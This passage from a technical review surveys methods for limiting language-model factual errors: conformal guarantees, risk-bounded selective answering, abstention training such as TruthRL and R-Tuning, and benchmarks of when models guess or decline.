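The guarantee can also be stricter than users need, because it treats an answer with one false claim out of twenty as a failure, just like an entirely false one. Kuwahara, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees*, criticise this rigidity. Their method, which selects sentences for summaries, lets the user choose what share of the important sentences a summary must keep. Conformal factuality can similarly require only a chosen share of the released claims to be true, but Mohri and Hashimoto found that this gained little.

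An operator might prefer to limit the average share of released claims that are false. This is harder because a stricter threshold can raise that share. If an answer has three true claims and one false one, a stricter threshold that removes only a true claim raises the false share from a quarter to a third. Conformal risk control, a generalisation of conformal prediction that limits an average loss, normally requires that the loss never rise as the threshold becomes stricter.

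Two recent methods avoid this requirement, but each has a drawback. *IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) checks descriptions of images. It computes an upper bound on the error for every candidate threshold and allows for the chance that some of these bounds are wrong. With 400 calibration images and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds, this allowance loosens a 10% error limit to 17%, and the looser limit holds with 90% probability. Here too, empty answers count as error-free.

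*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from the safest threshold and loosens it step by step, stopping before the estimated error exceeds the limit. The proof needs the extra assumptions that the loss changes smoothly and that replacing one calibration example barely moves the threshold. On medical questions, the method kept the share of false claims within the limit and retained more true claims than earlier methods.

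### An average over topics

The limit in conformal factuality is also an average over all questions. Suppose half of the employees' questions are about holidays and half are about pensions. If 2% of the released answers about holidays contain a false claim and 18% of those about pensions do, the average is 10%, which meets the stated limit of 10%. But an employee who asks only about pensions gets answers with false claims at nearly twice that rate.

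Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, solve this by letting the threshold depend on the question. An ordinary threshold is the number that minimises a lopsided penalty over the calibration answers. With a 10% limit, setting the threshold too low for an answer costs nine times as much as setting it too high by the same amount. Cherian and colleagues minimise the same penalty, but replace the single number with a formula that takes in features of the question, such as its topic. For any list of groups *G* chosen in advance, this gives

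P(no false claim remains, given that the question is in *G*) = 1 − *ε*

If the groups don't overlap, each gets its own threshold. The formula becomes useful when they do overlap, for instance when the company wants the limit to hold both for pension questions and for questions from new employees. The guarantee is still an average over calibration sets, and it doesn't cover groups that nobody listed.

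Cherian and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5's biographies of people with Wikipedia pages. With a single threshold, the error rate varied with how often people viewed the person's page. With the adjusted threshold, it stayed close to the limit for famous and obscure people alike, because the verifier removed more claims about obscure people and fewer about famous ones. The researchers allowed up to three false claims per biography because the claim scores were so weak on this dataset that allowing none would have made the verifier remove too much.

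In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) measured how far a single threshold misses its target on different topics. Language models wrote 300 answers on each of eight topics, including inventions, artworks and landmarks, and the target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the topics.

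| Threshold | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---:|---:|
| One for all topics | 73–86% | 65–88% |
| A separate one for each topic | 80–81% | 79–81% |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | 80–82% | 81–83% |
| Rubashevskii and colleagues' method | 79–82% | 78–81% |

With the single threshold, 35% of Gemma's answers about artworks contained a false claim, exceeding the 20% limit. Rubashevskii and colleagues' own method predicts a suitable threshold from the wording of the question, so it doesn't need topic labels. Its proof covers only the overall average, so its even results across topics are measured, not guaranteed.

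The single threshold and the wording-based threshold each removed about four-fifths of the correct claims. Cherian and colleagues' method removed even more of Gemma's output, about 89% of all claims on average, compared with 83% for the single threshold.

Cherian and colleagues also keep more text by lowering the guaranteed probability of correctness for difficult questions and telling the user what it is. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required removing nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. Across their medical questions, the stated probabilities ranged from 50% to 85% and matched how often the answers were correct. However, GPT-3.5 itself labelled the claims as correct or incorrect, by comparing them with reference answers partly written by language models.

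Better scoring lets a verifier keep more claims without weakening the guarantee. With the guarantee fixed at 90%, combining four ways of scoring a claim, instead of only counting repetitions, raised the share of claims kept from 24% to 39%.

### Limits on released answers

Users would benefit more from a limit on risk, which leaves out the empty answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, provide one for image classifiers, with a method called selection with guaranteed risk. The operator chooses a maximum risk *r* and a small probability *δ*, and the method finds a threshold such that

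P(risk > *r*) < *δ*

The probability is over calibration sets. At *δ* = 0.001, fewer than one set in 1,000 would produce a threshold that breaks the limit. This guarantee is stronger than that of conformal factuality, which holds only on average over calibration sets.

For a given threshold, the method counts the calibration answers that the verifier would release, *m*, and how many of those are wrong, *w*. It then finds the highest error rate that is still plausible, the value of *b* that solves

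Σⱼ₌₀ʷ C(*m*, *j*) *bʲ* (1 − *b*)ᵐ⁻ʲ = *δ*

The left side is the chance of seeing *w* or fewer errors if the true error rate is *b*. If the verifier releases 200 calibration answers and ten are wrong, the observed risk is 5%, but the upper bound at 95% confidence is 8.3%. Hoeffding's inequality is simpler but gives a looser bound of 13.7% for the same data, so the exact calculation is worth doing.

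An operator who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one is likely to choose one that looked good by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv therefore search by repeated halving, which takes 13 steps for 5,000 examples, and divide *δ* equally among the steps.

The experiment tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with a classifier that was wrong about 6.5% of the time. It used about 5,000 photographs for calibration and another 5,000 for testing, with *δ* = 0.001.

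| Risk limit | Risk in the test | Coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.92% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.49% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.86% | 96.0% |

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses the same kind of bound for language models. Its method computes an upper bound on the risk, with confidence 1 − *δ*/*K*, at each of *K* candidate thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the calibration results. It then chooses the threshold that releases the most answers among those whose bound is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the method reports that the limit is unattainable. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, it either reports this or keeps the risk within the limit.

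Implementations should follow the theorem rather than the algorithm printed in the paper, which tries every calibration answer's score as a threshold and uses the full *δ* each time. The proof doesn't cover that procedure. This bound and Geifman and El-Yaniv's both require the answers to be independent draws from the same source, a stronger condition than exchangeability.

FactTest (Nie et al., 2024) instead limits the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the verifier releases. It uses only the wrong answers in the calibration set to choose a threshold high enough that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, this rate is at most *ε*. Limiting the rate to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29 wrong answers in the calibration set.

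This doesn't determine the risk, which still depends on the base rate. But if the base rate changes and the wrong answers remain of the same kind, FactTest's limit still holds, whereas a limit on risk may not.

FactTest follows the Neyman–Pearson approach in statistics, which caps the rate of one kind of error and then minimizes the other. FactTest does not cap false rejections. *Ask for More Than Bayes Optimal* (2024) describes how to cap both kinds of error by leaving some cases undecided. A company could send the undecided drafts to a person.

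### Conformal abstention

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, start from coverage instead of error. The operator chooses the share of questions that the system should answer, *p*, and the method places the threshold by the same ranking argument as in conformal factuality. If no two answers have the same score, this gives the participation guarantee:

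*p* ≤ P(the system answers) < *p* + 1/(*n* + 1)

Xu and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to derive a guarantee of correctness. If *c* of the *n* calibration answers are correct, and *s* is roughly the share of those that the threshold keeps,

P(correct, given that the system answers) ≥ *s* / (*p* + 1/(*n* + 1)) × *c*/*n*

Suppose 600 of 999 calibration answers are correct and the operator wants to answer half of all questions. The threshold keeps 500 calibration answers, of which 400 are correct. The formula gives 79.8%, slightly below the 80% observed among those 500 answers.

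That leaves almost no margin for chance. The formula treats *c*/*n*, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy, and Xu and colleagues don't state a confidence level. In this example, nearly half of calibration sets would give a figure above the system's true accuracy. The exact calculation that Geifman and El-Yaniv use would give a lower bound of about 77% with 95% confidence, so the correctness guarantee is better read as an estimate.

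Xu and colleagues also propose a new score, which measures how strongly the answering model's stored knowledge shapes its internal activations. Across six datasets, an average of 75% of the answers released using this score were correct, more than with any other score they tried.

The guarantees in this section compare as follows.

| Method | What it limits | Confidence in the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
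| Conformal factuality | Share of all answers with a false claim, counting empty answers as correct | Average only |
| Cherian and colleagues | The same share within each listed group | Average only |
| Selection with guaranteed risk | Risk | More than 1 − *δ* |
| Dong and Shinnou | Risk | At least 1 − *δ* |
| FactTest | False acceptance rate | At least 1 − *δ* |
| Conformal abstention: participation | Share of questions answered | Average only |
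| Conformal abstention: correctness | Accuracy of released answers | None stated |

### Conformal factuality with retrieved documents

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested conformal factuality in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which give the model documents before it answers. They used biographies of 601 people, about 1,000 mathematics problems and 1,000 questions typed into Google. Every question came with a text that contained the answer or enough information to work it out, so the tests left out the errors that failed searches would add in real systems.

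GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, split the answers into claims and labelled them. The researchers compared entailment models with language models ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters for scoring the claims.

They also added measures that empty answers can't inflate. One is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and another is the share of those answers that are fully correct. A third counts how many of the drafts with enough correct information to answer the question still had enough after the verifier removed claims.

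At strict limits, the verifier removed most of the true claims with every scoring method tested, leaving many answers empty. Larger judges didn't reliably help. The smallest Qwen3 model (0.6 billion parameters) preserved useful answers about as well as the 32-billion version. DeBERTa, the small entailment model, matched or beat the language models as a scorer on the biographies. The researchers estimate that it needs about a thirtieth of the computation of gpt-oss-20b, one of those language models.

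### When the data shift

Chen and colleagues deliberately broke exchangeability by setting the threshold on GPT-4 answers labelled by Mohri and Hashimoto, then applying it to answers from smaller open models. For comparison, they also calibrated on 50 questions answered by the model being tested. When they calibrated on the GPT-4 answers, the share of correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict limits, and the drop was large for mathematics. Some entailment scores kept the share on target for one of the models, but only by removing many more true claims, and they didn't do so for the other models.

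A company would make the same mistake if it upgraded its chatbot and kept the old threshold. A change in what people ask can also invalidate the threshold. In the example with holidays and pensions, the average error is 10% when the topics are equally common. If pensions grow to 80% of the questions, it rises to 14.8%, although the model and the verifier haven't changed. Thresholds set separately for each topic would still work after this particular shift, because the error limit would hold within each topic whatever the mix.

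The company can detect some shifts without labelling anything, by comparing the share of claims the verifier removes now with the share it removed during calibration. A sudden change suggests the old threshold no longer fits. But if a new model makes false claims that score as high as true ones, the share removed may hardly change.

Chen and colleagues also tested errors of this kind. They replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test answers with distractors, which are plausible false claims. They used GPT-5 nano to write the distractors and to check whether each was a mistake the model might make, and kept only those that passed. The share of fully correct answers fell sharply as the number of distractors grew. It recovered somewhat at very strict limits, but only because the verifier also removed most of the true claims.

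Distractors were then added to the calibration set so that the threshold would account for them. With 25% distractors in the test set, calibrating on 10% left the system far below its target. Calibrating on 25% or more brought it back up, but many more answers were empty. The scores didn't separate distractors from true claims, so the system could meet the target only by withholding both.

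## How well do language models learn to abstain by themselves?

Language models can learn to decline questions they can't answer, but how well they do it varies greatly by the kind of question. Developers have two main ways to teach them. They can give a model examples in which the right response is "I don't know", or let it try out answers and reward it less for a wrong answer than for no answer.

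### Learning from examples

R-Tuning, a 2024 method, uses examples to teach a model to abstain. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a version of it in *TruthRL* to compare with their own method. They had the model write 256 answers to each training question and, if all were wrong, replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

This relabelling matters because training a model on facts it doesn't know can teach it to make things up. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on correct answers alone, the share of test questions it got wrong rose from 44.5% to 71.1%. Training it with the "I don't know" labels instead lowered that share to 39.5%, but lowered the share it got right by more, from 40.1% to 25.8%.

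The labels are a crude measure of which questions a model can answer correctly. A model that gets a question right only once in 100 tries still has a 92% chance of getting at least one of 256 answers right, and the method will then train it to answer that question. The labels also go out of date as training changes which questions the model can answer.

### Learning from rewards

TruthRL, a method by Wei and colleagues, gives the model a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, its expected reward is *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1. To maximize its expected reward, the model should therefore answer when *p* is above 50% and abstain when it is below.

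Other rewards require a different level of confidence. If abstaining earns *r* and an error costs *L*, answering is worthwhile when

*p* > (*r* + *L*) / (1 + *L*)

Wei and colleagues trained Llama separately with three values of *r*, all with *L* = 1. They tested each version on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents.

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence needed | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
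|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the required confidence from 50% to 75% cut correct answers by 6.1 percentage points and wrong answers by 3.6. About 63% of the withheld answers were therefore correct, which is consistent with the model withholding answers it was 50% to 75% sure of. When the required confidence rose from 25% to 50%, only about 13% of the withheld answers were correct, so the model seems to have been overconfident in that range.

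Training can adjust how often the model abstains without measuring its confidence. The model writes several responses to each question, and training makes a response more likely if its reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and "I don't know" 0. If five of eight responses are right, two are wrong and one is "I don't know", the average reward is 3/8, so abstaining becomes less likely. If two are right and five are wrong, the average is −3/8 and abstaining becomes more likely.

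A reward that separates only right from wrong can make abstaining less likely but never more likely. It counts "I don't know" as wrong, so abstaining scores below average when the group of sampled answers contains a correct one, and the same as every other answer when it doesn't. When Wei and colleagues used this reward, abstention quickly fell to almost zero. The model got 60.3% of the CRAG questions right, more than with TruthRL, but got 39.5% wrong.

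### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluations across the field reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model asked for a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing right, so a guess scores slightly more on average than "I don't know". Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so they end up favouring models that guess.

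*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains often and makes far fewer errors, but its accuracy is slightly lower.

Errors first arise when models learn to predict text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this training alone leads to false statements, even if the text contains no errors. They use the model's probabilities to classify statements as valid or invalid, and show that the rate at which the model generates errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This applies only to models whose probabilities match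 their training text in a certain sense. The errors aren't inevitable, because later training can change that match, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would make none.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for errors in the question. If a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none, answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence when the penalty is 1, above 75% when it is 3, and above 90% when it is 9. This is close to Chow's rule for machines that read numerals, except that the model has to get the penalty from the question and adjust to it.

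This was tested on four models with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The first three columns of figures, calculated from the published scores, show the results when no penalty was stated. The last two give the average score when one point is deducted for each error.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score, penalty not stated | Score, penalty stated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
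| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the penalty helped all four models. They abstained more when the penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, every model scored below zero, so it would have done better by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues had each model answer twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. This cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to 14% of all questions but also cut its accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the change. When the questions stated how wrong answers would be penalized, the same kind of check raised every model's score, whatever the penalty.

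### Replies to the guessing argument

heise online's *How OpenAI explains why LLMs appear confident when they have no idea* welcomes the proposal but calls it a profound intervention. It compares benchmarks to the tennis world rankings, where a change in the scoring forced players, tournaments and sponsors to rethink their strategies. AI companies would face something similar, since rankings also influence investors and customers.

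Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely say how sure they want a model to be before it answers. A model that abstains well when a question states the penalty for a wrong answer may still guess when it doesn't. Their scoring also doesn't account for hedged answers such as "I would guess...", which may be more useful than either an unhedged answer or a refusal.

Their test shows that accuracy scores discourage a method that reduces errors, but not that such scores caused today's models to guess. Wei and colleagues' experiment is more direct evidence that incentives matter, because it changed the reward while keeping the model and the questions the same. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) cites another explanation, a theory by Guo and Li that overconfident errors result from the most efficient use of limited memory. The two explanations are compatible, but if Guo and Li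 are right, better grading may not remove all the errors.

### AbstentionBench and reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include questions nobody can answer as asked. In one example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. Other questions rest on a false premise, have no known answer, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.

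Models' abstention performance ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better. Versions of Llama with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer. Surprisingly, they abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models. They abstained less even in mathematics, where reasoning models are strongest. The researchers made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting everything before the final question, and the reasoning models often invented the missing figures.

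Letting s1.1 write up to 4,096 tokens of reasoning instead of 512 improved its accuracy but not its abstention, which stayed level on one dataset and got worse on another. OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results in a similar test.

The models' reasoning often expressed doubt that the final answer left out. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, likewise found that reasoning models can recognise that a question is flawed and still answer it. An external verifier could look for such doubts, but it would have to be selective. When Kirichenko and colleagues counted doubts in the reasoning as abstention, they also flagged more questions that the model should have answered.

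The 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. A small language model also classified each response as an abstention or not. It was right 88% of the time on a sample of responses from two ordinary models, but it may have been less accurate on responses from reasoning models.

### Does the finding hold for newer models?

Later results also suggest that reasoning training reduces abstention. Liang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company. R1 declined fewer unanswerable questions on all three of their tests: 52% against 58%, 9% against 31%, and 64% against 72%. But these models are hardly newer than the ones in AbstentionBench, so the results don't settle whether reasoning training still reduces abstention.

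OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 57% of questions right on a test of factual knowledge, a record when it was released in April 2026. When it didn't know the answer, it gave a wrong one nearly nine times out of ten instead of abstaining, so it answered more than a third of all questions incorrectly. The website Live in the Future reports these results from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

So at least one leading model of 2026 still guessed most of the time when it didn't know. This doesn't show that reasoning training caused the guessing, because there is no version of GPT-5.5 without that training to compare it with. Reasoning models also seem to differ in how often they abstain. When Kalai and colleagues gave no instruction about penalties, Claude Opus 4.5 abstained on about a third of the questions and Gemini 3 Pro on about 1%.

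### Training models to notice what is missing

Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, learned to decline unanswerable questions and explain what is missing. One such question asks for *x*² + *y* but never defines *y*. On these questions, Liang and colleagues rewarded the model with 0.3 for answering "I don't know" and 1 if it also identified the missing information. On answerable questions, they gave 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for "I don't know".

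Unlike TruthRL's reward, this one encourages guessing when a question has an answer that the model hasn't learned, because it scores a wrong answer higher than an admission of ignorance. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly if the question is answerable. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward only if the model assigns a probability above 60% to the question being unanswerable, even if it can explain why the question can't be answered.

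| Unanswerable questions declined | Before training | After training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% | 68.1% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% | 40.1% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% | 91.4% |

The large gain on Abstain-Test came on questions from the same sources as some of the training data. Much of that gain didn't require training, since the untrained model declined 59.2% of the unanswerable questions when given five worked examples in the prompt. The trained model also declined 20.4% of the answerable questions, slightly more than before training.

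The training data had to include unanswerable questions. Without them, the model declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable questions on Abstain-Test, although it got more of the answerable ones right. When the penalty for declining answerable questions was removed instead, the model declined 82.4% of the unanswerable questions but also 36.2% of the answerable ones.

*Learning Evidence Sufficiency Boundaries for Selective Answering in Grounded Multi-Hop QA* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the question fixed and varies the evidence. Suppose an employee asks whether she can take parental leave. At the first level, the model gets only the page on dental insurance. At the second, it gets the rule that requires 12 months of service. The third level adds her start date, which makes the evidence sufficient, and the fourth adds a payslip that repeats the date. The model should abstain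 at the first two levels and answer at the last two.

Training compares the probability of the answer with the probability of abstaining. It penalises the model if the answer is too likely at the second level, too unlikely at the third, or much less likely at the fourth than at the third. The researchers made 2,400 such sets of four and trained a 3-billion-parameter model in four ways. The last column covers separate questions with insufficient evidence.

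| Training method | Abstained, insufficient levels | Ready to answer at third level | Unsupported answers, separate questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evidence boundary | 93.4% | 83.3% | 9.5% |
| Special token for rejecting | 92.5% | 93.0% | 10.1% |
| Similar to R-Tuning | 90.4% | 57.0% | 16.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0% | 100% | 77.8% |

Any training that included examples with insufficient evidence made a very large difference. The new method's lead over the special token was very small and was measured with only one model and one training run. Both methods abstained on nearly a quarter of ordinary answerable questions.

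### When a refusal contains an answer

A high refusal rate doesn't always mean that a model withholds answers. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) tested three image-reading models on 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the images. Before training, the models refused 14% to 35% of the questions. After training on example refusals, or with ORPO, a method that teaches a model to prefer one response over another, they refused 84% to 95%.

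Some responses both refused and answered, as in "The photo doesn't show where she works, but she is probably a nurse." Under the same conditions, these mixed responses made up at most about 5% of a model's output before training and as much as 33% after. A program that searched for phrases such as "doesn't show" would count the nurse response as a refusal, even though it gives the user a guess.

Refusals also depended on the wording and position of the instructions. Asking the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points. Moving that instruction from before the question to after it lowered refusals by about 8 points in two models and raised them by 15 in the third. The images hadn't changed, so a refusal is only weak evidence that a model has noticed what is missing. The effect of stated penalties might be just as sensitive to wording, although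 Kalai and colleagues found similar performance with a second wording in a small test.

### Why answer rates collapse

Trained models tend to settle near one rate of answering, and sometimes near 0% or 100%. The reward explains part of this. If a model abstains on a question with probability *a*, its expected reward under TruthRL is

(1 − *a*)(2*p* − 1)

The model earns the highest reward by always answering when *p* is above 50% and never answering when *p* is below 50%. This works well if the model can tell which questions it knows. If it can't, every question looks equally uncertain, and the best policy is to answer all of them if its average accuracy is above 50% and none if it is below.

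Even a model that avoids the extremes may have a narrow range of answer rates. With TruthRL, raising the required confidence from 25% to 75% lowered the answer rate only from about 85% to 66%. Wei and colleagues found that Llama was highly confident in its outputs even before training. If the model's confidence falls between two thresholds on only a few questions, switching thresholds barely changes the answer rate. Each switch also requires a new round of training.

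These results come from a few small models, so the tendency they show may not hold generally. After training, instructions and changes to a model's internal activations can still shift the refusal rate. In Suresh and colleagues' tests, changing the activations raised it by 1 to 15 points.

Further training can also change how often a model abstains. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected 2.5% of a model's training examples for their estimated influence on abstention and rewrote the responses. This raised or lowered abstention in all four models they tried, depending on the rewrite. A company that trains a model further on its own data should therefore measure abstention again afterwards.

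### From one benchmark to another

A good result on one benchmark doesn't guarantee few errors on another. Wei and colleagues trained Llama on CRAG and tested it on other question sets. The figures below are for TruthRL with its usual reward. The model received retrieved documents for every set except GSM8K, which consists of math problems.

| Test | Questions answered | Of these, wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
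| CRAG | 76.0% | 25.5% |
| NaturalQuestions | 78.6% | 31.7% |
| HotpotQA | 67.2% | 22.2% |
| MuSiQue | 30.9% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 13.1% |

MuSiQue questions require several steps, and the model abstained on most of them. Even so, about half of the answers it gave were wrong, twice the rate on CRAG. With a reward that makes answering worthwhile only above 50% confidence, the model would have scored slightly better by abstaining on every MuSiQue question.

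R-Tuning, by contrast, made a model abstain too often. Before R-Tuning, the model got 83% of GSM8K problems right. After R-Tuning on CRAG, it abstained on 91.3% of them and got only 2.4% right. It had learned to abstain on difficult factual questions, but it also abstained on mathematics problems it could solve.

An average error rate applies only to the questions tested, and these training methods don't ensure any relationship between error rates on different kinds of questions. A company can still get a statistical upper bound on its own chatbot's error rate by labelling a sample of answers to its users' questions. If the bound is too high, the company can retrain the model, change its instructions or add an external check.

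## Does an external check withhold better than a trained model?

On short factual questions, an external check that measures a model's confidence picks out wrong answers about as well as a model trained to abstain. The trained model can still make fewer errors, because its training also improves its answers. Zhang and colleagues separated the effect of abstaining from the effect of better answers by comparing systems that answer the same share of questions.

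### Why coverage has to be equal

In their earlier example, one hypothetical model answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and the other answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Which one scores better depends on how the metric treats abstentions. Accuracy over all questions counts an abstention as an error. The share of all questions answered wrongly treats it like a correct answer, so a model could lower that share by abstaining at random. Some researchers subtract wrong answers from right ones, which scores an abstention halfway between the two.

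A fair test compares the two models at the same coverage, the share of questions for which an answer is released. Suppose a model trained to abstain answers 500 of 10,000 questions and gets five wrong. A second model answers 8,000, but an external check can release only the 500 answers with the highest confidence scores. If fewer than five of those are wrong, the second model with its check is the better system at 5% coverage. A model trained to abstain usually has only one coverage, so Zhang and colleagues set the check's threshold to match it.

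### Better answers or better abstentions?

At a fixed coverage, a system can lower its risk in only two ways. It can write fewer wrong answers, or it can withhold more of the wrong ones in place of right ones. Zhang and colleagues turn this into an exact formula:

risk = *r*₀/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*

Here *c* is coverage, and *r*₀ is the share of questions that the original model gets wrong when it answers everything. Answering ability, *A*, is the net number of answers that training corrects (wrong answers made right minus right answers made wrong) divided by the number of answers released. Distinguishing ability, *D*, is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong.

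One case compares TruthRL, which uses rewards to train a model to abstain, with a check called semantic entropy. For this check, the model answers each question ten more times, and a program groups the answers by meaning. If all ten agree, the entropy is zero and confidence is highest. If they split evenly into two groups, the entropy is 0.69, and it rises as the answers spread across more groups.

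The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the quiz questions came from TriviaQA. TruthRL answered 72.7% of them. The table scales the results to 1,000 questions.

| | TruthRL | Semantic entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original model's wrong answers | 398 | 398 |
| Of these, withheld | 235 | 237 |
| Net errors corrected by training | 45 | 0 |
| Wrong answers released | 118 | 161 |
| Answers released | 727 | 727 |
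| Risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

Each system withheld answers to 273 questions, and the external check was slightly better at choosing which ones to withhold. TruthRL had the lower risk only because training corrected 45 more answers than it made wrong. For TruthRL, the formula gives 54.7 − 6.1 − 32.4 = 16.2%.

Zhang and colleagues repeated this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. These are the average distinguishing abilities over the nine combinations:

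| Who or what decides | Distinguishing ability |
|---|---:|
| Check on the answer's word probabilities | 59.5% |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 74.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 84.6% |
| TruthRL | 84.3% |

Semantic entropy was slightly ahead of TruthRL in six of the nine combinations. TruthRL still had a lower average risk, 26.9% against 31.3%, because its answering ability averaged 5.1 points.

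The comparison depends heavily on the choice of check. In the TriviaQA case, 44% of the answers that the word-probability check withheld were wrong, compared with the 40% expected from random withholding. A study that compared TruthRL with that check alone would make learned abstention look far better.

The formula scores every abstention by the original model's answer, so TruthRL gets credit for declining a question that the original model got wrong, even if the trained model could now answer it.

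### Training for accuracy first

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train a model only for accuracy and then use a check to decide which answers to withhold. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". Their training gives the model +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. After training, the check scores each answer, and the system withholds those that score below a threshold.

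TAPS did best with a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activations at the end of an answer to predict whether the answer is right. Developers fit the probe on answers already labeled right or wrong. The table gives average risks at each trained method's own coverage. UCPO is designed to keep a model's answer rate from collapsing during training.

| Trained method | Trained model | Probe on original model | TAPS with probe |
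|---|---:|---:|---:|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, three versions | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

TAPS therefore had 1.5 to 9.4 points lower risk. Against R-Tuning and UCPO, even a probe on the original model was enough to win.

TAPS's lead over TruthRL is much less secure. TAPS won 17 of 27 comparisons, and its average advantage came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where its risk was 5 points lower. On the other two models, its risk was 0.3 points higher. It seems fairer to call the two methods equal on risk and to prefer TAPS for its adjustable threshold.

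Accuracy training can also damage the signals that a check relies on. With Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, training raised the risk under semantic entropy from 32.1% to 34.8% at R-Tuning's coverage, even though the model answered more questions correctly. Risk under the probe, which the researchers refitted after training, fell from 31.5% to 28.3%.

### Can a trained model be adjusted?

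Developers can change TruthRL's reward for abstaining and retrain the model, but this gives them little control over coverage, the share of questions the model answers. In eight of nine settings, coverage varied by less than five points across three very different rewards. In another test, Zhang and colleagues raised the reward from −1, which penalizes abstaining as much as an error, to −0.9. Coverage dropped abruptly from nearly 100%, and raising the reward further had only small or erratic effects.

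Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, explain mathematically why training can get stuck. If a model answers with probability *π*, the reward's effect on this decision during training is proportional to *π*(1 − *π*). That factor is 0.25 at *π* = 50%, but only about 0.01 at *π* = 1%. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from the model's original behaviour, but the same factor weakens the penalty's effect. Training therefore does little to make a model that has almost stopped answering answer more often.

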